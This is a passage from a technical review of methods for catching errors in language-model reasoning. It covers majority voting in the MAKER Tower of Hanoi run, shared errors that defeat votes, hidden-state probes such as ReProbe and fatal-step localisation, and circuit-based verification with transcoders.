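Even a model that gets one move in ten wrong would probably complete the puzzle with k = 8, if the assumptions held.

### How the cost grows

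Raising k by one divides the chance of a wrong winner by about p/(1 − p), so the system can take on that many times more steps at the same overall risk. With p = 0.999, the factor is 999. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target probability t of a perfect run, it is

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p).

For t = 0.95, p = 0.999 and a million steps, the right-hand side is 2.4, so k has to be 3.

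Each vote raises the right answer's lead by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. That is 3.006 votes for p = 0.999 and k = 3, and 10 votes for p = 0.9 and k = 8. A run of s steps takes about sk/(2p − 1) votes, and since k grows with ln s, the total grows as s ln s. If only a share v of the replies pass the red-flag rules, the number of calls rises by a factor of 1/v. The calls for one step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence.

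Now suppose each call makes m moves. Two replies count as the same answer only if all m moves match, and a reply is entirely correct with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues assume the only serious competitor to the correct reply is one particular reply with a single error, which has probability (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. Together, these two make up a fraction pᵐ⁻¹ of all replies, and the rest are wasted. For a given k, the cost is therefore 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as high as with single moves, so it grows exponentially with m.

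The exponential matters much more for a weak model than for a strong one. With p = 0.9, bundling ten moves multiplies the cost by 2.6, and a hundred moves by about 34,000. With p = 0.999, bundling a hundred moves adds only about 10 percent. It could even save money in practice, because the formula omits the cost of repeating the instructions in every call. For a model this accurate, the better argument for one move per call is that p would not stay at 0.999 in a long reply, where each move follows a growing text that may contain errors.

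### The run with 20 disks

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated several models' error rates on random moves and used the formulas to project the cost of a full run. Small non-reasoning models had error rates similar to those of more advanced reasoning models. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3. They drew the first vote for each move at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and the others at 0.1, which allows a little randomness. The system discarded replies longer than 750 tokens.

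The run finished without an error. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as the theory predicts, so nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. If the model's error rate on it had been one in a thousand, a race that long would practically never happen, so its error rate on this move must have been far higher. The previous move had put disk 1 on the first peg. The other two pegs held these disks, listed from bottom to top:

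- Middle peg: 13
- Last peg: 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2

The right move is to place disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14, which is at the bottom of the last peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 to that peg. Meyerson and colleagues see no apparent reason why this move was so hard. Part of the explanation may be that the misreading leaves exactly one move that looks legal, as there should be under the strategy, so the model has no sign of an error. Further samples drawn after the vote confirmed that the right answer was the most common one.

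Red-flagging helped mainly with moves like this. The error rate was around one in a thousand for shorter replies and about one in ten for replies over 700 tokens, but long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which both of the first two votes were wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, there should have been at most one or two such moves in the whole run. There were many more when the system accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding these replies removed some of the excess.

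A test on 10,000 random moves before the run had found none on which the model erred twice, but a sample of this size can easily miss a rare problem. If 50 of the million moves were unusually hard, the sample would contain 0.5 of them on average.

### What made the puzzle suitable

The prompt gives the model a complete strategy. If the last move was not of disk 1, the model moves disk 1 one peg clockwise; otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone. As Meyerson and colleagues say, the experiment therefore tests whether a model can carry out instructions a million times. They leave open whether important real problems can be split into such small steps. They also tried a version on multiplication of large numbers, in which models split the problem themselves and vote on how to split it. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem tested and about 95 percent of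 the six-digit ones.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar success with a procedure supplied in advance. One copy of an open OpenAI model directed the calculation of MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent operations. Other copies did each operation three times and returned the majority result. The copies computed the fingerprint without an exact calculator.

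Each Hanoi move also has only one right answer, so a program can count votes by comparing text. In ordinary reasoning, a step can have several correct answers. After the line 4 × 24 = 96, one reply may continue with 96 ÷ 4 = 24 and another with 96 − 96 ÷ 4 = 72, and a text comparison would count these as votes for different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could group equivalent answers, though its mistakes would then affect the count.

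An ordinary program could have checked the moves without voting. The format rules already require every position to contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, which is a small check of the content. A rule against placing a larger disk on a smaller one would have eliminated both wrong answers to move 10,241. Voting is more useful for tasks where no such program exists, but those tasks are also harder to split into small steps, and it is harder to tell when two answers agree.

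### When the likeliest answer is wrong

The formulas use one value of p for every step, but a single hard step can determine whether the run succeeds. If p is 0.6 on one move, the wrong answer wins that move 23 percent of the time with k = 3. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time with k = 3 and 1.7 percent with k = 10, so raising k makes an error more likely. Either case would barely change the average p over a million moves.

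*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows this with a different puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces must swap sides on a narrow board by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model again receives the strategy and makes one move per call, with k = 3. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that OpenAI's o4-mini solved.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One vote per move | Voting, k = 3 | LEAD |
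|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

Voting solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves but failed on a checkers puzzle of 195 moves. On Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every move. On the larger checkers puzzles, it was near zero for most moves but above 50 percent for a few. The usual mistake was leaving out one red piece when writing out a long row of them.

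LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, accepts a move if all the first votes agree. Otherwise the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the system votes among the versions of the disputed move in these continuations. Voting on continuations from the current position alone solved none of the puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, so the improvement depended on also starting from the previous position. LEAD gives up some of the isolation that MAKER relies on, and it used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting.

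Unanimous first votes can be wrong too. On the largest checkers puzzle they tried with GPT-5.2, Pushkin and Abbé expected 17 agreeing votes to be wrong often enough that the method would almost never succeed, so they used 70 votes instead.

### What it means for errors to be shared

Separately sampled replies to the same prompt tend to fail together because some prompts are harder for the model than others. Researchers often describe this problem as correlated errors, which can be misleading because the replies don't influence each other. For whole problems, Bay and Yearick (2026) report in *When More Sampling Hurts* that there is almost no dependence between attempts at a given problem, but large differences in difficulty between problems. A vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. MAKER's assumption that errors are independent is thus largely the assumption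 that no step is much harder than the rest.

Some evidence suggests that a stable preference for one wrong answer does not fully explain why wrong votes agree. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often wrong votes would agree if each question had its own fixed answer probabilities. This accounted for practically all of the agreement in five open models, but for 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics in the GPT-4.1 family, which includes the model MAKER used. The two groups of models were sampled differently, so the difference may not come from the models themselves.

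The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculate an example in which a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and no answer 10 percent of the time. A vote over 16 replies is right 7.4 percent of the time if the wrong answer is always the same, and 88.7 percent of the time if there are 32 equally likely wrong answers.

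Something like this helped with move 10,241. The two wrong answers moved disk 13 to the same peg, but one put it at the bottom of the stack and the other at the top. Because MAKER compares positions as well as moves, it counted their votes separately. Reasoning models may benefit less from such differences between wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons.

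### How shared errors defeat a vote

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how shared faulty evidence affects a majority vote among nine voters who answer yes or no. If each voter is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 1.96 percent of cases. If all nine rely on the same faulty evidence in one case in ten, and each is then wrong 80 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 11.57 percent of cases. Adding voters would lower this only to about 10 percent, because a larger group is almost certain to get the cases with faulty evidence wrong.

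Agreement also becomes a poor sign that an answer is right. If the voters are wrong 90 percent of the time in the faulty cases, all nine agree on the wrong answer in 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9 percent, of all cases. They agree on the right one in 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or 12.1 percent. Almost a quarter of unanimous votes are therefore wrong. Krishnamaneni and Kurni find that, when only a limited number of extra checks is possible, checking cases at random is then better than checking the closest votes, and starting with the unanimous ones is better still. MAKER instead draws extra votes for contested moves and accepts three identical replies at once, even if they are wrong.

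These calculations use invented voters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, studied votes by real models on 183 disaster-response tasks. For each task, the model had to combine tools such as flood mapping and damage assessment into a plan, and the vote was on whole plans rather than single steps. Depending on the model and the sampling method, a correct plan was among the candidates but lost the vote on 10 to 19 percent of tasks. In an audit of 60 of these losses, 57 of the winning plans contained real errors, such as using the wrong tool or sending the wrong result to the next tool. The other three differed from the reference plan only in the order of independent steps.

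Few of these votes were close when GPT-4o-mini answered the same prompt 32 times. The correct plan came within two votes of the wrong winner on only one of 18 such tasks, so requiring a lead of three would hardly have helped. Taking 32 samples instead of one only raised the number of tasks solved from 118 to 121. Errors also recurred when Qwen3.5-9B attempted the tasks twice. On 24 of the 25 tasks where a correct plan lost both times, the same wrong plan won both times.

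The most promising remedy is to vary the prompt. On one task, a wrong plan received 25 of GPT-4o-mini's 32 votes with one prompt and only one vote with another. When Li and Li tested Qwen3.5-4B on sorting 16 words, they shuffled the words differently for each call. This raised the accuracy of the vote by 21.1 percentage points, while the accuracy of single replies stayed essentially unchanged. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, though they did not need to for Hanoi.

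*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports no benefit from giving each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases or working backwards. Another option is to use different models as voters, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves in the checkers puzzle.

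## Reading the model's hidden states: ReProbe and its limits

A vote can't expose a mistake that the model makes almost every time, because it compares only the model's answers. The hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token, may contain information about a mistake that never appears in the text. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input and predicts some property, here whether a piece of reasoning is correct. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

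P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Researchers fit the weights w on hidden states from reasoning they already know to be right or wrong, and leave the language model unchanged. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds little computation. But only people with access to the model's internals can use one.

### Judging answers in the middle of a trace

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try again, so one trace can contain several candidate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states reveal which of these are right. They split each trace at paragraphs containing a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each piece and compared it with the known correct answer. The probe received the last layer's hidden state for the last token of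 each piece. In the faulty pens trace, that would be the state at the end of 63 ÷ 9 = 7, and a good probe would give that answer a low probability of being correct.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of six open reasoning models and four datasets, with at most about 1,000 problems per dataset. In 15 of the 24 combinations, the selection procedure produced the simple linear form above. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes transferred well between the two mathematics sets, but the Llama probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, little better than guessing.

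Hidden states carry some of this information before the model has written the answer. On MATH, the Llama probe was about 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way through a piece and 79 percent accurate at the end. But about 77 percent of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be almost as accurate as the probe was at the end of a piece. The AUROC is better evidence that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones.

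Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to end the reasoning as soon as an answer scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the model wrote 19 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6 percent, while with 0.85 it wrote 24 percent fewer and its accuracy was 88.2 percent. Early stopping in interwhen relies on repeated answers, whereas a probe could reject the 7 in the pens problem however often the model repeated it.

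A probe can predict success before the model has written anything. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) used hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would solve a problem. Accuracy ranged from 60 to 76 percent on three mathematics datasets, each balanced so that guessing would score 50. There are no steps to evaluate at that point, so the probe must be using something about the question, presumably how hard it is for this model. A classifier built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached 54 to 69 percent from the text alone. A probe that seems to evaluate reasoning may therefore partly be responding to the problem itself, which doesn't help identify which step to regenerate.

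### How ReProbe scores a step

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe for individual reasoning steps that has fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with 1.5 to 8 billion for the PRMs in the paper's comparison.

ReProbe has two versions. One takes as input the hidden states of every token in the step, from all of the model's layers. The other takes attention weights, which show how strongly the model drew on each of the five preceding tokens when it processed a token, and logits, which are the raw scores it gave to the most likely next tokens.

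To score the step 4 × 24 = 84, ReProbe first compresses the input for each token to 512 numbers. A single transformer layer, the basic building block of language models, then combines information across the step's tokens. ReProbe averages the results into one vector, and a two-layer network converts it to a probability that the step is correct. ReProbe processes only the current step's tokens, but their hidden states depend on all the text before them. When it scores the later step 84 − 21 = 63, its input can therefore contain information about the earlier error.

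When Ni and colleagues replaced this design with a linear layer that labels each token separately, average PR-AUC fell by 0.124, which put the probe well behind the best PRM. They also tested which tokens matter by replacing the input for one token at a time with an average. The last token mattered most in about 40 percent of steps, and a full stop mattered most in 27 percent, so the useful information seems to collect where a step ends.

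### Labels and training cost

The training data consists of about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 problems from PRM800K. Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions for each problem, with one step per line and its thinking mode off. A judge model then received the problem, the reference answer and the whole solution, and marked each step as correct or incorrect. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, in one setting and Qwen3-8B itself in the other.

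Ni and colleagues call the second setting self-supervised, which slightly overstates it, since Qwen3-8B also receives the reference answer when it judges its own steps. Still, the method needs no human step labels or rollouts, so it is much simpler than the usual PRM training methods.

ReProbe reports a labeling cost of about $200 per model, although its discussion of limitations says that the DeepSeek-R1 labels cost more than $2,000. Training took about 4 GPU-hours for the hidden-state version and about 32 for the attention version, which took longer because the fastest ways of computing attention don't save the weights that the probe needs.

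A PRM can score text from any model, but a probe works only for the model whose hidden states it was trained on, so each new model requires new labels and new training. Further training of the same model can also make a probe less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a different kind of probe while a model was trained with reinforcement learning on coding. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at every stage recovered about half of that loss, for a final score of 0.792.

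### How well ReProbe finds wrong steps

The tests covered three mathematics datasets, three kinds of planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and two sets of general questions. Both ReProbe and the PRMs were trained only on mathematics. The table gives the PR-AUC for finding Qwen3-8B's wrong steps. It compares the hidden-state version of ReProbe, trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM with the best overall average.

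| Tasks | Random guessing | Best PRM | ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.498 |
| Planning | 0.533 | 0.738 | 0.801 |
| Question answering | 0.121 | 0.382 | 0.467 |
| All eight datasets | 0.278 | 0.565 | 0.604 |

Every method scores high on planning because about half of the planning steps are wrong. On question answering, a different PRM came closer to ReProbe, with an average of 0.454. Untrained measures of the model's uncertainty, such as the probability it gave to its own words, averaged 0.326 at best. The hidden states contain much information that these simpler measures miss.

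Artem Shelmanov, one of the project's leaders, explains in MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026) that a probe trained on mathematics can work on travel plans because ReProbe measures confidence, which is "more or less universal across domains". This is plausible, but it means that if Qwen3-8B is wrongly confident that 4 × 24 is 84, ReProbe may well pass the line, whereas a PRM that has learned arithmetic could still reject it. Consistent with this, combining the two worked better than using either alone. On MATH, the attention version scored 0.529, a PRM 0.586, and a simple combination of their scores 0.613.

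The test labels also came from DeepSeek-R1, so Ni and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones. The two agreed on 95 percent of about 17,000 steps from PRM800K. On some 1,000 further steps that the researchers labeled themselves, agreement ranged from 87 percent for university-level proofs to 99 percent for science questions. These rates are good, but errors are rare on some datasets. Only 6 percent of Qwen3-8B's steps on GSM8K are wrong, so a judge that errs on 5 percent of steps could add almost as many false labels as there are real mistakes. The gap of 0.016 between ReProbe and the PRM on mathematics is too small to be good evidence that one is better than the other.

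ReProbe's lead is less consistent with other models. For Phi-4, the attention version scored 0.448 on average and the best PRM scored 0.474. In thinking mode, where each sentence counts as a step, ReProbe was slightly ahead for Qwen3-1.7B (0.447 against 0.427) and behind for Qwen3-32B (0.585 against 0.613). Its weakness with Qwen3-32B was in mathematics, where it scored 0.631 and the PRM scored 0.748.

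### Choosing traces and steering them

In the best-of-N test, Qwen3-8B generated ten traces per problem, or five for planning, and each verifier selected one. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 59.8 percent for a single trace, 61.5 percent with the best PRMs, and 61.9 to 62.8 percent with the four versions of ReProbe. At least one trace was correct on about 76 percent of the problems, so every verifier missed most of the possible gain.

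Majority voting, which needs no verifier, was possible on three datasets. ReProbe matched it on GSM8K and beat it by about 2 points on StrategyQA and about 4 points on ScienceQA. With Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, ReProbe picked a correct trace 60.6 percent of the time, no more often than the model's own token probabilities did. The best PRM picked a correct trace 63.0 percent of the time.

Beam search showed larger differences. The search kept five partial traces and tried five continuations of each. Across seven datasets, it solved 76.6 percent of problems with the best version of ReProbe and 71.6 percent with the better of two PRMs. With another version of ReProbe, which used attention weights and DeepSeek-R1's labels, it solved only 70.0 percent, so the choice of version mattered as much as the choice between a probe and a PRM.

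Some of the difference also comes from one bad result for the PRM. On GSM8K, a single trace from Qwen3-8B is right 95.6 percent of the time. With the PRM guiding the search, accuracy fell to 80.4 percent, while the best version of ReProbe reached 98.8 percent.

### Could the text have been enough?

A probe can be accurate without detecting anything about the reasoning itself, because hidden states also encode the text's length, format and topic, any of which may happen to predict mistakes. In Sahoo, Jain and colleagues' *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but each kind came from its own benchmark, so the probe could succeed just by recognising the benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed differences in source, length and number of answer options.

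The usual safeguard is a *text baseline*, a classifier that makes the same prediction from the written text alone. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used one in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their probe predicted from the first step of a Qwen2.5-3B trace whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used the words of the same step scored 0.59. They conclude that the model detects errors that its text does not show.

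The evidence for this is limited. The 0.79 comes from only 89 traces, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84, and word counts are a weak baseline. A prediction from the first step also doesn't show that the model has detected an error, since Afzal and colleagues got useful predictions before the model had written a first step.

The same probe was of little use for choosing between answers. When Yuan and colleagues used it to pick one of 12 traces, it picked a correct one 62 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a majority vote. Most of its apparent skill may come from telling hard problems from easy ones, which raises the AUROC over a mixed set of problems but can't help choose between traces for the same problem. The probe did rate wrong traces as somewhat more suspect than right ones on the same problem, so difficulty doesn't account for all of its skill.

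ReProbe's text baselines are PRMs trained on other models' solutions with other labels. ReProbe itself was trained on Qwen3-8B's own solutions, labeled in much the same way as the test data. A text classifier trained on the same 32,000 traces would be a fairer control. Without one, we can't tell how much of ReProbe's lead comes from the hidden states and how much from better-matched training data.

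### Three ways to reach a wrong answer

Even a probe that reliably detects failure may not show what to do about it. A system could sample again, go back to an earlier step, or give up, and the best choice depends on why the trace failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, divide wrong traces into three kinds:

- In a *capability gap*, the model had practically no chance of solving the problem from the start.
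- In a *near miss*, the model could still have reached the right answer at every point, but didn't.
- In the remaining traces, success was possible until one step made it practically impossible. The paper calls this the PIT step, and *fatal step* is a plainer name.

More attempts are a waste when the model lacks the ability to solve a problem. When an attempt nearly succeeds, it makes sense to sample another. When one step ruins a trace, the model could continue from just before that step.

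Rollouts decide which kind a trace belongs to. The researchers estimate the recoverability V from eight rollouts at the start of the problem, after each of the first two steps and after every second step from then on. (They check some of these points again with 16.) The *best reachable value* at step t is the highest recoverability at that step or any later one in the trace:

V*(t) = max V(t′), for all t′ ≥ t.

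If V* is 0.1 or lower at the start, the trace counts as a capability gap. If it stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace counts as a near miss. Otherwise, the fatal step is the first at which V* falls to 0.1 or below. The table gives invented examples, showing how many of eight rollouts succeeded.

| Kind of failure | At the start | After step 2 | After step 4 | After step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
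| Near miss | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Fatal step | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, step 6 is the fatal step. The zero after step 2 doesn't count because half of the rollouts from a later point in the same trace succeeded.

Subhnil and colleagues applied this to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. Each model wrote 144,000 traces on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong traces, about 53 percent were capability gaps, 38 percent had a fatal step, and 9 percent were near misses.

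Some of these may not be capability gaps. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout had to finish within 4,096, so a problem that needs a long solution could look unsolvable because the rollouts hit the token limit.

### Which failures the probe missed

The main probe in this study predicts whether the final answer will be right. It takes hidden states from two layers, at one token per step, and its only training label is whether each trace ended correctly. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models.

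The text baseline used eleven features of the trace, such as how often it contains sentences that check or abandon earlier work, where the final answer appears, and how long the sentences are. It scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead of about 0.04 is statistically clear but below the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as evidence that the probe uses the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction by about 0.04, so the score carries some information that those features don't.

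The probe misses a wrong trace if it gives the answer at least a 50 percent chance of being right. The table shows how often this happened.

| Kind of failure | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

These rates sound worse than an AUROC of 0.81 would suggest, mainly because of the cutoff. About 83 percent of the larger model's traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe should rarely give a trace less than a 50 percent chance of being right. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

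The ranking of the failures is more worrying than the rates, because a different cutoff wouldn't change it. Given a random fatal-step trace and a random near miss from the larger model, the probe gives the fatal-step trace the better score 76 percent of the time. The probe most readily flags the failures that resampling the next few lines could still fix. Problem difficulty, trace length and the chance of success at the start don't fully explain the difference, at least for the larger model.

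If the probe measures something like confidence, this ranking makes sense. A model that adopts a wrong approach may develop it fluently and answer without hesitation. Near misses may contain more visible wavering between answers. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The scores depend heavily on how the probe was trained, and the same hidden states can produce the opposite ranking. A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained on rollout success rates for the wrong traces. It gave the fatal-step trace the better score only 40 percent of the time, which reverses the order. The two probes also differ in other parts of their training, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, the comparison shows that a label for final correctness is a poor choice for telling these failures apart.

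Hidden states may not be necessary for this task. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) use statistics computed across several failed attempts at the same problem to predict which kind of retry will help. But such a method needs several failures before it can make a prediction, whereas a probe can score the first attempt.

### Looking for the fatal step

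If a probe could locate the fatal step, a system could roll back to just before it without running rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe for this purpose with the 4-billion-parameter model. The probe takes the hidden states of a complete trace and picks the step most likely to be fatal. A pick counts as correct if it is within two steps of the labeled fatal step.

The researchers compared the probe with a rule that uses only the length of the trace. Fatal steps typically come 70 to 75 percent of the way through, so the rule always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the length. On 2,289 traces, the rule was right 46.9 percent of the time and the probe 46.3 percent. They trained the probe ten times with different settings or random starting points, and it never beat the rule.

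For the 8-billion-parameter model, they tested only a probe that estimates recoverability at each step. It was right at best 43 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the length rule.

But on about a third of the traces, either the probe or the rule was right and the other was wrong. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged five probes, the average beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two settings. So the probes seem to pick up some information beyond length, but not enough to be useful.

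The results might have been better without a mistake in extracting the hidden states, which often gave the probe states from too early in the text. For about half of the traces, the state used for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

The labels are also noisy. With eight rollouts, one success is enough to keep a prefix above the threshold, so a prefix with a true success rate of 5 percent would pass about a third of the time. This would make the fatal step appear later than it is. Checking some prefixes with 16 rollouts reduces this problem, but in a second, smaller set of rollouts, about 10 percent of the fatal-step traces shared with the first set still fell into a different category. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the more important of the two problems.

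Zhu and colleagues, who studied a smaller model, found that most switches to invalid reasoning come in the first 30 percent of a trace. This is compatible with fatal steps coming late, because a model can make its first mistake early and still have a reasonable chance of correcting it for thousands of tokens. In the pens problem, the first wrong line is 4 × 24 = 84, but the fatal step might be a much later one in which the model stops checking and commits to 7.

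### Why both sets of results can be right

The two studies use the same family of models and both train small networks on hidden states, but otherwise they have little in common.

| | Ni and colleagues | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether a step is wrong | Whether, why and where a trace fails |
| Labels | A judge model's verdict on each step | Final answers and rollouts |
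| Reasoning | Mostly short solutions, one step per line | Long thinking traces |
| Tasks | Mathematics, planning, general questions | Hard mathematics |
| Input | Every token of the step, all layers | One token per step, two layers |
| Main comparison | PRMs | Text features and trace length |

The labels probably matter most. A judge can mark 4 × 24 = 84 as wrong from the line itself, and the hidden states at that line plausibly reflect some uncertainty about the sum. Whether the line is fatal depends on what the model would do next, which can vary from one continuation to another. Two copies of the same line, with the same hidden states, could belong to a near miss in one trace and be fatal in another. A probe that runs while the model is writing can at best estimate the risk. (This doesn't excuse the probe that looked for fatal steps, which had the whole trace.)

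The length of a "step" also differs greatly between studies. In Ni and colleagues' main tests, Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH problems average about 200 tokens, or about 33 per step. Subhnil and colleagues merged paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens, so one of their steps is usually longer than a whole solution in the other study. A single hidden state has to represent that entire step, and even correctly identifying the faulty step would leave at least 400 tokens to search for the mistake.

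Their baselines also differ. ReProbe's results show that a small probe can replace a much larger PRM for short, explicit steps, particularly outside mathematics, but they don't show how the probe compares with a lightweight text classifier trained on the same data. In the October study, such a classifier came within 0.04 of the probe, although it was predicting final answers rather than judging steps. On planning tasks, where half of the steps are wrong, a step's position in the trace might also help predict whether it is correct, but Ni and colleagues did not test that.

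Work on a third target supports the view that the choice of label matters. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for the first locally wrong step by measuring how a trace's hidden states move from one step to the next. On data like its training data, their method locates this step better than earlier probes and uncertainty measures. But only the version that needs correctness labels for the trace it is checking transfers reliably to other models and datasets. A system checking new reasoning would not have those labels, so it would have to use the version that works without them.

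## Tracing the computation behind a step: circuit-based reasoning verification

A probe can give a step a low score, but the score doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes *circuit-based reasoning verification* (CRV), which is meant to show this. CRV builds a graph of the computation behind each step, reduces the graph to a list of numbers, and trains a classifier on those numbers to predict whether the step is wrong. The researchers, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes short solutions without a long thinking trace. They intend CRV for developers who have full access to a model and want to debug it.

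### Replacing parts of the model with transcoders

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then transforms the current token's hidden state. An MLP is hard to interpret because many of its internal values are active at once, and a single value may respond to several unrelated things.

A *transcoder* is a substitute for an MLP. It takes the same input x and learns to imitate the MLP's output y, but it works through a very large set of *features*, nearly all of which are zero for any given token:

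a = TopK(ReLU(W₁x + b₁)), ŷ = W₂a + b₂.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Training adjusts the weights to bring ŷ as close to y as possible. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of Llama's 32 layers on general text, using 32 high-end GPUs. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which 128 can be active at a time. With so few active, a feature often responds to something a person can recognise, such as multiplication. The *replacement model* is Llama with these transcoders in place of its MLPs.

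### The attribution graph

An *attribution graph* records which features influenced which others, and how they affected the model's next token, for one particular text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that CRV's software is based on. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. There are also *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The edge from a node s to a node t has the weight

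A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If two features with activities 2 and 3 connect to a third with strengths 0.5 and −0.2, the edges are 1.0 and −0.6, and the third feature receives 0.4. The sum works out exactly because the method holds attention fixed at the pattern from the original run.

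Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives an idea of what a graph for the pens problem might contain. The model added the numbers along parallel paths. One path used their rough sizes and arrived at something near 92. Another used only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promoted answers ending in 5. Together these paths selected 95. If Llama multiplies in a similar way, the graph for 4 × 24 = 84 could look like this invented example:

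| Part of the graph | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 4, ×, 24, = |
| Early features | "multiplication", "number near 24", "ends in 4" |
| Middle features | "answer between 80 and 100", "answer ends in 4" |
| Late features | "write 84" (strong), "write 96" (weaker) |
| Next token | 84 (60 percent), 96 (25 percent) |

A person could see from this graph that the model estimated the size well and got the last digit wrong.

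CRV, however, builds its graph at the last token of the finished step, not at the equals sign, and traces back from the model's prediction of the next token. By then, 84 is part of the input. The features that produced it can still appear in the graph if they influence later tokens, but the graph does not directly record how the model produced 84.

Zhao and colleagues also took the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had started writing the new one. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Boolean logic, and stayed at 0.70 on word problems. Much of the signal that predicts an error is therefore present before the model writes the step. Some of that signal probably reflects how hard the next step is, as with the probes that predicted success from the question alone.

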